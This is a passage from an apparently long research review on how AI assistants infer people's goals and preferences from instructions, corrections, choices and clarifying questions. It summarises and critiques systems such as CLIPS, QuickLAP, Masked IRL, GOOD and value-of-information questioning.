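| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal, cheapest way | – | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
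| Literal, random way | – | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

A perfect score for inferring the goal was impossible because some puzzles were deliberately ambiguous. CLIPS's judgements about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average human judgement. CLIPS also helped in ways the literal assistants could not, such as fetching two red keys for someone who had asked for one but needed both.

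The advantage over watching alone depends partly on timing. In these tests, every assistant stopped updating its belief after the instruction. When the assistants kept learning from the human's later steps, the actions-only version chose 90% of the best help in the grid world instead of 40%, and its plans were only 15% longer than those in the CLIPS row. In the household, its plans were then slightly shorter on average than those of CLIPS with continued learning, although one case in which the human and the assistant got stuck waiting for each other raised CLIPS's average. An instruction mostly saves time when the assistant can wait and watch, and helps more when the first move matters.

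The results also call for caution because the researchers wrote the puzzles and instructions, simulated the human who finished each task, and chose by hand which actions people would mention. In one grid puzzle, the human's earlier steps were inefficient for their true goal, and CLIPS confidently helped with the wrong one. GPT-4V scored poorly largely because it misread the picture, for example by missing which doors blocked which gems, so its score is weak evidence of what newer models could do.

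### Fusing a remark with a nudge

A list of goals is a poor fit for preferences that come in degrees, such as how much room a car should leave around a traffic cone. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a driver who corrects a semi-autonomous car by turning the wheel and speaking at the same time. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features, including distance to cones, distance to puddles and position in the lane, and the car has to learn the weights.

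A turn of the wheel is ambiguous because it changes several features at once. Swerving around a cone also takes the car out of its lane, so a car that learns only from steering may conclude that the driver dislikes staying in lane. QuickLAP uses two calls to a language model to interpret the remark. The first marks which features it is about. The second estimates how much each weight should change, $\mu_i$, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Both calls include the effect of the steering on every feature, so "Stay away!" can mean something different beside a cone than beside a puddle. The weight of feature $i$ then changes by

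$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\, \Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\, \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

$\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the driver's correction changed the feature. $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty about the language model's estimate, which is large when the model's confidence is low. $\Lambda_i$ measures how strongly the update favors the old weight, and it is very large for features the remark is not about.

Suppose the driver says "Watch the cone!" and swerves, so that the cone feature rises by 0.4 and the lane feature falls by 0.2. The language model proposes a change of 2 to the cone weight and 0 to the lane weight. Let $\Lambda$ be 1 for the cone. If the language model's estimate is certain, $\sigma^2$ is 0 and the cone weight rises by 2. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the cone weight rises by (0.4 + 2) / 2 = 1.2. If the estimate is useless, $\sigma^2$ is very large and the cone weight rises by 0.4, as it would from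 steering alone. The lane weight hardly changes in the first case because the proposed change is 0, and in the other two because its $\Lambda$ is about a million.

Abi Nader and colleagues also limit each proposed change to five times the size of $\Delta\Phi_i$, so the car learns nothing from a remark about something the steering did not affect.

The formula may count some evidence twice. The language model's input already includes the effect of the steering when it proposes $\mu_i$, and the update then adds that effect again as though its errors were independent of the proposal's. The formula's results also depend on uncalibrated confidence scores.

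#### Simulated drivers and real ones

In simulated driving, Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error in the learned weights after four corrections. Their abstract reports a reduction of more than 70%, but the results varied a lot from scene to scene.

| Scene | Steering only | Steering, limited to features the remark is about | QuickLAP | Reduction from steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
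| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

Marking the relevant features helped in every scene, but estimating the size of the change helped more. Even a vague remark, "Be careful", reduced the average error across scenes from 0.51 with steering alone to 0.28, and "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17.

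A version that left $\Delta\Phi_i$ out of the formula did about as well in simulation. In this "language only" version, the language model was still given information about what the steering had done. When that information was also removed, the system could no longer interpret vague remarks.

The result changed with ordinary drivers. Fifteen non-experts watched the driving they were supposed to teach, then corrected the car with a steering wheel and their voice. QuickLAP learned weights with significantly less error than either the steering-only or the language-only version, and participants preferred it to both. The drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The steering and the remarks each provided a useful check on the other. The evidence is modest, since there were only 15 participants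 and all of them taught a behaviour chosen for them, but it is a good reason not to rely on simulated speech when deciding whether actions still matter.

### Saying which details to ignore

A demonstration contains far more detail than the person meant to convey. If someone guides a robot arm in a curve around a laptop, the path may happen to pass close to a person, and the robot can't tell which fact mattered. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses language to filter out such accidental details in inverse reinforcement learning. In the paper, a robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers, mostly positions and angles, describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

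The simplest way to use this mask, $m$, would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, but then one mistake by the language model would hide something important. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$th number, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The penalty grows when a supposedly irrelevant number affects the reward. If the demonstrations strongly suggest that the number does matter, the model can still use it despite the penalty.

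Instructions can also be incomplete, and the demonstration helps to interpret them. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the laptop suggests that the person meant "Stay away from the laptop". Listeners interpret speech in a similar way, by comparing what someone said with what they could have said instead.

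In simulation, Hwang and colleagues tested how often the learned reward gave the better of two paths a higher score. A model that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times more data to do equally well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect masks but badly with the language model's masks, while the penalty worked with both.

For vague instructions, the rewritten commands included the right one 76% of the time. Rewriting mainly helped the language model rule out irrelevant numbers. With a vague instruction, only 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 71% after rewriting and 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. The test was narrow, with six preferences about one object each and vague commands made by deleting words from clear ones.

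Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. Compared with the best available path, the paths chosen using the learned reward lost 45% less reward than those of the model without masks. With perfect masks they lost 59% less, so errors in the masks still reduced the reward.

### What the words contribute

| | CLIPS | QuickLAP | Masked IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant learns | Which goal on a list is the true one | Weights on a few named features | A reward function over 19 numbers |
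| What the language model provides | The probability of the sentence for each possible command | Relevant features, the change in each weight, and a confidence | A mask, and a clearer version of a vague instruction |
| What behaviour provides | The probability of each step under each plan | The change in each feature | A path to compare with the shortest one |

In CLIPS, words help to select a goal. In QuickLAP they divide the credit for a correction among the features, and in Masked IRL they mainly mask out features that don't matter. A mask contributes the least of the three, since an assistant can know that the laptop is relevant without knowing whether to approach it or avoid it. It has to learn that from the demonstrations and from the wording of the instruction, which the reward model also receives. But a mask is also the easiest to get right from a short remark, because people who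 say "mind the laptop" make clear what they care about without saying how much.

The systems also reason in different directions. CLIPS has a speaker model, which starts with a plan and gives the probability of a sentence. Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to model how people produce free-form remarks, so QuickLAP goes straight from the remark to an estimated preference, and Masked IRL does much the same. CLIPS can have a speaker model only because it assumes that people talk about a few planned actions, so "I'm in a hurry" would match none of its commands. The other two can accept a wider range of remarks, but they rely on a language model to account for what else the person might have said, and there is no separate term to inspect if it gets this wrong.

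The three systems did different tasks, so their scores can't show which approach is best. The principle also extends to more than two sources. *MAVRL* (2026) combines several types of feedback by giving each its own likelihood, and approximates the result because exact inference is generally intractable. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that people state a broad goal while their actions show how they intend to achieve it.

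CLIPS, QuickLAP and Masked IRL all need a designer to list the goals, features or measurements in advance. But when a cook says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil, there may be too many possible dishes to list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible dishes as the cooking proceeds, and reports fewer mistakes than with words or actions alone.

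## Can language models infer goals from open-ended conversation?

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *open-universe assistance game*, in which the assistant has to work out what the possible goals are as well as which ones the person has, because no designer could list every combination of requirements in advance. In the paper's example, someone planning a cake starts by asking for cake ingredients, then says that it should be a vanilla cake for twelve, and mentions only when asked that it can't contain dairy.

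The original assistance game has a single, fixed reward parameter, $\theta$, from a known set. The open-universe version replaces it with a set of goals, $\{\theta_t^i\}$, whose number and content may change at each step $t$. Each goal is written in ordinary language, such as "no dairy". The transition function now covers changes in both the goals and the world, and the shared reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. Once the right items are in the shopping cart, the goals they satisfy leave the set.

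Counting satisfied goals is a crude way to measure success. Suppose a person with a dairy allergy wants a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve, made with their favourite flour. A vanilla cake for twelve made with that flour and butter satisfies three of the four goals. A dairy-free chocolate cake for twelve made with another flour satisfies only two, but it is the only one the person can eat. Ma and colleagues say that the framework could also include constraints, which would fix this, but they use only goals.

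They call exact inference in this game intractable because a goal can be anything a person might put into words. They approximate it with GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue", but don't claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

### How GOOD keeps track of goals

An earlier version of GOOD, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), applies Bayes' rule to a short list of goals. Its speaker model is a language model prompted to role-play a person with a particular goal, which gives the probability of the user's actual words under that goal. The list also includes an "Unspecified" goal, for which the language model role-plays a person without being given their goal.

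Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa", "I want noodles" and "Unspecified", all equally likely, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". In this made-up example, the language model gives the remark a probability of 1 in 10,000 for cocoa, 0.5 in 10,000 for noodles and 4 in 10,000 for "Unspecified". The assistant then updates the probabilities of the three goals to 18%, 9% and 73%. Because "Unspecified" is the most likely, the assistant prompts the language model for new goals. Suppose it proposes iced tea, for which the remark has a probability of 20 in 10,000. If all four goals start out equally likely, iced tea gets a probability of 78%.

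The "Unspecified" goal lets the assistant notice when nothing on its list explains the user's words well. But the 78% is probably too high. The assistant thought of iced tea because of the remark, and then counted the same remark as evidence for it. A proper calculation would use iced tea's probability before the remark, when it was one of many drinks the assistant hadn't listed.

The later version of GOOD has no speaker model. In each round, a language model reads the conversation and writes new candidate sets of goals, including some that the user has only hinted at. It also removes sets that have become irrelevant or unsafe. To rank the rest, GOOD repeatedly shows a language model two sets and asks which better represents what the user wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely,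 each gets one loss point. A set $g$ with $w_g$ win points and $l_g$ loss points then has the score

$$\frac{w_g + 1}{w_g + l_g + 2}$$

This score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard Bayesian model for estimating a success rate from a few trials. GOOD acts on sets with a score of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02, and treats the others as topics for more conversation. Three wins and no losses give a score of 0.875, which meets the score threshold. With one loss, a set needs eight wins to meet it.

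The score is not the probability that the user has those goals. Suppose nothing in the conversation favours a vanilla cake over a lemon one. Each beats three poor candidates and ties with the other, so both score 0.89. The user wants only one cake, so neither should have a probability above 50%, but GOOD would treat both as settled. Similarly, the variance shrinks when the system runs more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new.

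The earlier version uses Bayes' rule to weigh goals, to decide when it needs new ones, and to drop any goal that stays the least likely for several rounds. The language model generates the new goals and can also remove old ones independently. The later version uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how often a set would win a language model's comparisons, not how likely the user is to want it.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Bayes' rule. It personalises a chatbot by keeping five weighted descriptions of what the user might prefer, such as concise answers about implementation. When the user picks one of several responses, a language model estimates how much a person who fits each description would value each response. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into choice probabilities, and the system multiplies each description's weight by the probability of the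 actual choice under that description. However, the language model revises the descriptions to fit that choice before the system reweights them, so the same evidence counts twice.

### Does keeping a list of goals help?

Ma and colleagues tested the later version of GOOD as a grocery shopper, a household robot in a simulator and a Python programmer. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the users. It received a written profile, such as a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake, and instructions not to reveal its preferences too quickly. One baseline planned from the full conversation and the other from a summary of it, and neither kept a list of goals. Language models also scored the results, using rubrics that covered the conversation, the actions and the finished cart or code.

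In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the finished task, though it cost somewhat more per round. This standard is lenient because the researchers tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each baseline. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the rubric penalised any system that didn't show its goals, so the baselines could hardly have scored well.

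A smaller study compared the language-model judge with human raters. One version of GOOD used the pairwise comparisons, and the other asked a language model for the most likely set of goals. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| System | Groceries: people | Groceries: language model | Robot: people | Robot: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goal list | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
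| GOOD, asks for the most likely goals | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |

People clearly preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline but saw little difference between the two. This suggests that writing down the goals helped and that the more elaborate scoring added little. Ma and colleagues report correlations between the human and language-model scores of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. Both figures match correlations computed from only the three averages in each domain, which are too few to validate the language model as a judge. In the robot domain, the language model rated the pairwise version 28 points above the simpler one, a difference people didn't see.

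The pairwise comparisons did much better in a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included four phrasings of every answer option, the comparisons ranked a correct one first every time, while directly asking a language model for the most likely candidate worked 59% to 63% of the time. But when a language model had to generate the candidates, with no guarantee that any was correct, accuracy with pairwise comparisons fell to 33%, compared with 37% for a model that just answered the question. The test used questions with set answers instead of conversations, but the results suggest that thinking of the right goal is the harder part of open-ended inference.

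### Do language models update their beliefs correctly?

GOOD and many assistants with no explicit list of goals rely on language models for most of their judgements about the user. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models learn about a person, using an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' flight game. This version removes the customer's messages, so the assistant has to learn from choices alone.

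In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. All are equally likely, including some who prefer long or expensive flights. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

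| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step, giving them the flights as plain numbers, or extending the game to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason in words would perform.

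*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models are better at identifying a user's type than at using that knowledge. It tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model read 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's type and their rating of another film.

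Samanta and colleagues measured the *total variation distance* between each model's probabilities and those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, scaled from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
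| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

Larger models came closer than smaller ones to the ideal reasoner when inferring the user's type, but were further from it when predicting the rating. Some gap in the rating predictions was unavoidable because the models had only each type's average rating for each film, while the ideal reasoner also had the spread of ratings. That doesn't explain why the gap grew with model size, but overconfidence may be part of the reason. In a simpler task with a biased coin, smaller models adjusted their predictions too little to the evidence, while larger ones often pushed theirs too far towards 0% or 100%.

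In another BayesBench task, simulated patients described their symptoms in conversation, and some exaggerated or played them down. A model had to judge both how the patient talked and how urgent the case was, much as Goodman and Frank's listener infers a speaker's habits together with their meaning. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but they still didn't reliably take it into account when judging urgency. Several models' judgements improved when the question stated the inferred style.

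Qiu and colleagues had similar success splitting the problem in two. They asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and had a program work out the best flight from those ratings. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the models directly. This result supports the division of labour in CLIPS, where a language model interprets the words and a planner does the rest.

### Why a Bayesian's guesses teach more than the right answers

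Training Gemma on the Bayesian program's recommendations worked better than training it on the correct answers, even though the program was often wrong. The same was true of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating good guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs.

Correct answers can be poor training data. Suppose a user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the fastest, and the next screen offers a choice between a cheap flight and a fast one. Some users with this history want the cheap flight and others want the fast one, so training on correct answers gives the model different answers for the same history and options. The Bayesian program has only the information the model has, so its recommendation is always based on the available evidence.

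*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained Gemma models more closely. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Its uncertainty also tracked the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30, though both models were more decisive than the program. When the model trained on Bayesian guesses was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

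The researchers also looked for beliefs inside the models by training simple statistical models, called *linear probes*, to predict the program's beliefs from a language model's internal activity. The probes worked better on the model trained on Bayesian guesses than on the one trained on correct answers. When the researchers transferred the first model's beliefs into the second, the second improved but still did worse. It therefore seems to have had less accurate beliefs and been worse at turning them into choices.

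Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses what to ask. In a film-recommendation task, the program asks a simulated user to compare pairs of films, then recommends one the user hasn't seen. The language model learned to write down its estimate of the user's preferences before each question. With training, the films it recommended went from an average of halfway down the user's ranking to a tenth of the way down, close to the program's 7%. Models trained only on the questions and recommendations, without the written estimates, gathered much of the information but made worse recommendations.

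Such training generalises better to tasks that resemble the original one. After training on flights, Qiu and colleagues' Gemma model improved from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products in a simulated web shop. All three tasks involve learning someone's preferences from repeated choices. Li and colleagues trained separate models to recommend films, work out hidden logic circuits and guess secret words, and found little transfer to a task outside the training set. Training may therefore teach a model how to learn about a certain kind of preference without making it a general Bayesian reasoner.

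### Knowing people and knowing this person

An assistant can make good recommendations without learning anything about its user. Suppose 80% of travellers always take the cheapest flight and the other 20% always take the fastest. An assistant that always recommends the cheapest flight is right for 80% of travellers on the first screen, and for the same 80% on the hundredth. It has a good prior but never updates it. An assistant that updated the same prior would be right for everyone after one screen on which the cheapest flight wasn't the fastest.

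Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the simulated users with 500 people. Each participant stated their preferences and then chose a flight from each of five sets. The untrained language models, which had done badly with simulated users, performed well after seeing a single choice but didn't improve after that. Their explanation is that real people have predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, and that the models already had general knowledge of these preferences. This knowledge didn't help with the simulated users, whose preferences were random.

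The models trained on Bayesian guesses kept improving as they saw more of a person's choices, and in at least some of the three model families they did better than the versions without this training. Their advantage was large for participants whose choices always matched their stated preferences. Many participants were less consistent, which made their choices hard for any system to predict. With these human users, the trained models even outperformed the Bayesian program, which was ideal only for users who fit its assumptions that every set of preferences was equally common and that nobody ever chose inconsistently.

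A high score with real or realistic users therefore doesn't show that an assistant has learned about the individual. Both of GOOD's baselines had access to the conversation, so the experiments don't measure how well an assistant would have done by buying ingredients for a typical cake without asking anything. Samanta and colleagues separated knowledge about the individual from knowledge about people in general by hiding the films' titles and genres. The models could no longer rely on what they knew about film fans, but the larger ones still got better at identifying the user's type as they saw more ratings.

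HyperTrace provides some evidence that a system can learn the preferences of individual real users. Shen and colleagues tested it on 50 users from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbot responses. After 20 turns, their system predicted which response a user would choose 61% of the time. The best alternative, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences, was right 54% of the time. Both used GPT-5 and had the same general knowledge, so the difference probably comes from how they used the person's history. But the systems learned from choices between responses, which are easier to interpret than passing remarks. *AlpsBench* (2026), a benchmark based on real conversations between people and language models, reports that current models struggle to interpret what users reveal about themselves only implicitly.

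## When should the assistant ask a question instead of acting?

If a traveller's remarks don't make clear which flight they want, an assistant can ask. But each question takes the traveller's time, and some answers wouldn't change the booking. Decision theorists weigh these considerations using the *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work published in 1956 and 1966.

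The calculation starts with the best the assistant can do right now. If its belief is $b$, and $r_\theta(a)$ is the reward of action $a$ to a person with goal $\theta$, that is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, r_\theta(a)$$

Each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the belief to some $b_y$ by Bayes' rule. The net value of the question is then

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c(q)$$

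The sum is the expected reward if the assistant responds in the best way to whatever answer it gets. The formula subtracts the reward of acting now and the cost of asking, $c(q)$. The assistant should ask the question with the highest net value, or act if no question has a positive net value.

Suppose the person has one of two goals, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the right one earns 10 and acting on the wrong one loses 10, so acting now on the more likely goal has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The assistant can ask which goal the person has, but the answer may be unreliable.

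| How often the answer is right | Expected reward after asking | Value of the answer, before costs | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 8 | 4 | 0.46 bits |
| 60% | 4 | 0 | 0.02 bits |

If the answer is right 60% of the time, hearing the less likely goal raises its probability only from 30% to 39%. The assistant should still act on the other goal, so the answer can't change what it does. In this example, an answer is useful only if it is right more than 70% of the time. If asking carries a penalty of 5, the assistant should ask when the answer is always right but not when it is right 90% of the time.

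Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question's expected value is never negative. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this well-known result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. An assistant could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, so asking can't make it worse off on average. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its belief correctly and still has the same options after the question.

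### Information that changes nothing

The last column of the table shows a common alternative way to choose questions, *expected information gain*:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y, q)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. A question scores well if its answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matters.

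Suppose the traveller in the example wants either a JetBlue flight or a Delta one, and is equally likely to prefer a window seat or an aisle seat, but both flights have only middle seats left. A reliable answer about seats provides 1 bit, more than the 0.88 bits from a reliable answer about the flight, yet it is worth nothing for this booking. It may be worth something for the next one. Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If every gain and loss were ten times larger, a reliable answer about the flight would be worth 60 instead of 6 but would still provide 0.88 bits.

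The value formula can also give the wrong result if the assistant looks only one question ahead. In the example, one or two answers that are each right 60% of the time have no value. But if three independent answers all name the less likely goal, the assistant should switch to it, and this possibility raises the expected reward from 4 to 4.4. An assistant that evaluated one question at a time would miss this gain because it would never ask the first question.

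### Letting a language model ask

These formulas score questions but don't generate them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 generate questions without a formula. They told it to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, then to predict the person's decisions from the conversation. The 388 participants each spent five minutes conveying their preferences about one of three subjects: which articles they would read online, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

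GPT-4's yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than participants' own descriptions in all three domains, although the difference for moral reasoning was not statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. People can also misdescribe their own preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

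In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used a Bayesian program to choose the questions. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. The program considers comparisons between articles with two features each, and picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into words and invents two example articles. After the reader chooses one, the program updates its probability distribution over the weights the reader gives the features.

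Handa and colleagues tested this with about 40 people per condition, who later chose between real newspaper articles. OPEN predicted their preferences better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, and better than a version of OPEN in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, but OPEN's Bayesian program can't use free-form answers.

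Information gain is a reasonable measure for a news recommender, because the recommender will face many decisions it can't foresee. But a question about an obscure topic would score as high as an equally informative one about politics, even if articles on the obscure topic hardly ever appear.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate every part of the value formula. The model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals, generates possible answers to each candidate question, and estimates how those answers would change the probabilities. The researchers tested this method on guessing animals, diagnosing patients, recommending flights and shopping online. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence was high enough, tuning both alternatives separately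 for each task and each penalty for asking.

The value-based method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a mixture of animal guessing and higher-stakes diagnosis, the scores were:

| Cost of each question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
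| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

If its estimates were correct, the method would on average score at least as well as an assistant that never asks. The negative score in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions and asked too many. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals.

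Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same principle to an assistance game in which the human and the assistant take turns talking. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose and weigh five possible intentions behind a request, and to suggest five questions. For each question, REVOIR predicts how a person with each intention would answer and estimates how good its response to that answer would be. Messages incur a penalty only if they exceed a word limit that the user sets.

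In one test, the assistant answers ambiguous factual questions and can first ask a simulated user what they mean. A language model grades the final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the conversation ends with the assistant's answer:

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
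| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, lowest word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, highest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Asks until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Same prompt, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Sees the right answer and rephrases it | 0 | 0.619 |

The version that maximised information gain asked more questions and gave slightly worse answers. But REVOIR was hardly better than ordinary prompting when both asked a similar number of questions. Making 20 attempts with the same prompt worked better than either, though it used more computation. REVOIR's advantage over prompting was clearer when both were used with two larger models.

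It also did well in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions.

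### Too few questions and too many

More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low". Its answers did not consistently improve either, and the researchers suggest that it spent the extra effort composing an answer instead of considering what the user meant.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) measures how often models ask when they should and when they shouldn't. Its main test uses questions about financial tables. Some are ambiguous, such as a request for one amount when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. All the models below are versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and the score measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one.

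| Version | Asks when the query is ambiguous | Asks when the query is clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompted to decide whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The prompted model produced clarifying questions more often for clear queries than for ambiguous ones. The fine-tuned model produced none, although its training examples included them.

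CIGAsk, the researchers' method, uses reinforcement learning with two extra rewards. The first is based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer, so a question about an irrelevant detail earns none of this reward. The second adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one.

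The trained model still asks many unnecessary questions. Only 16% of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, the initial query was clear in about three in five of the conversations where the model asked a question.

Asking about the right subject is a separate skill, which Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested with 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. An operator knows facts that are missing from the request and the records, but answers only questions about specific objects. For each hidden fact $h$, an optimisation program calculates the *regret* of not knowing it:

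$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\ \text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\ \text{with } h)\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$, which ranges from 0 for the best plan to 1 for an impossible one. The regret is the largest loss the safest plan could have, so the researchers can calculate it without knowing how likely the fact is. The regret is zero if the same plan is best either way. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the planner loses nothing by not asking.

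Many hidden facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan. For example, one vehicle's early return changes the best route, while another's doesn't. Four leading language models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they were given all the facts at the start. So the models could plan fairly well but had trouble working out what they needed to know.

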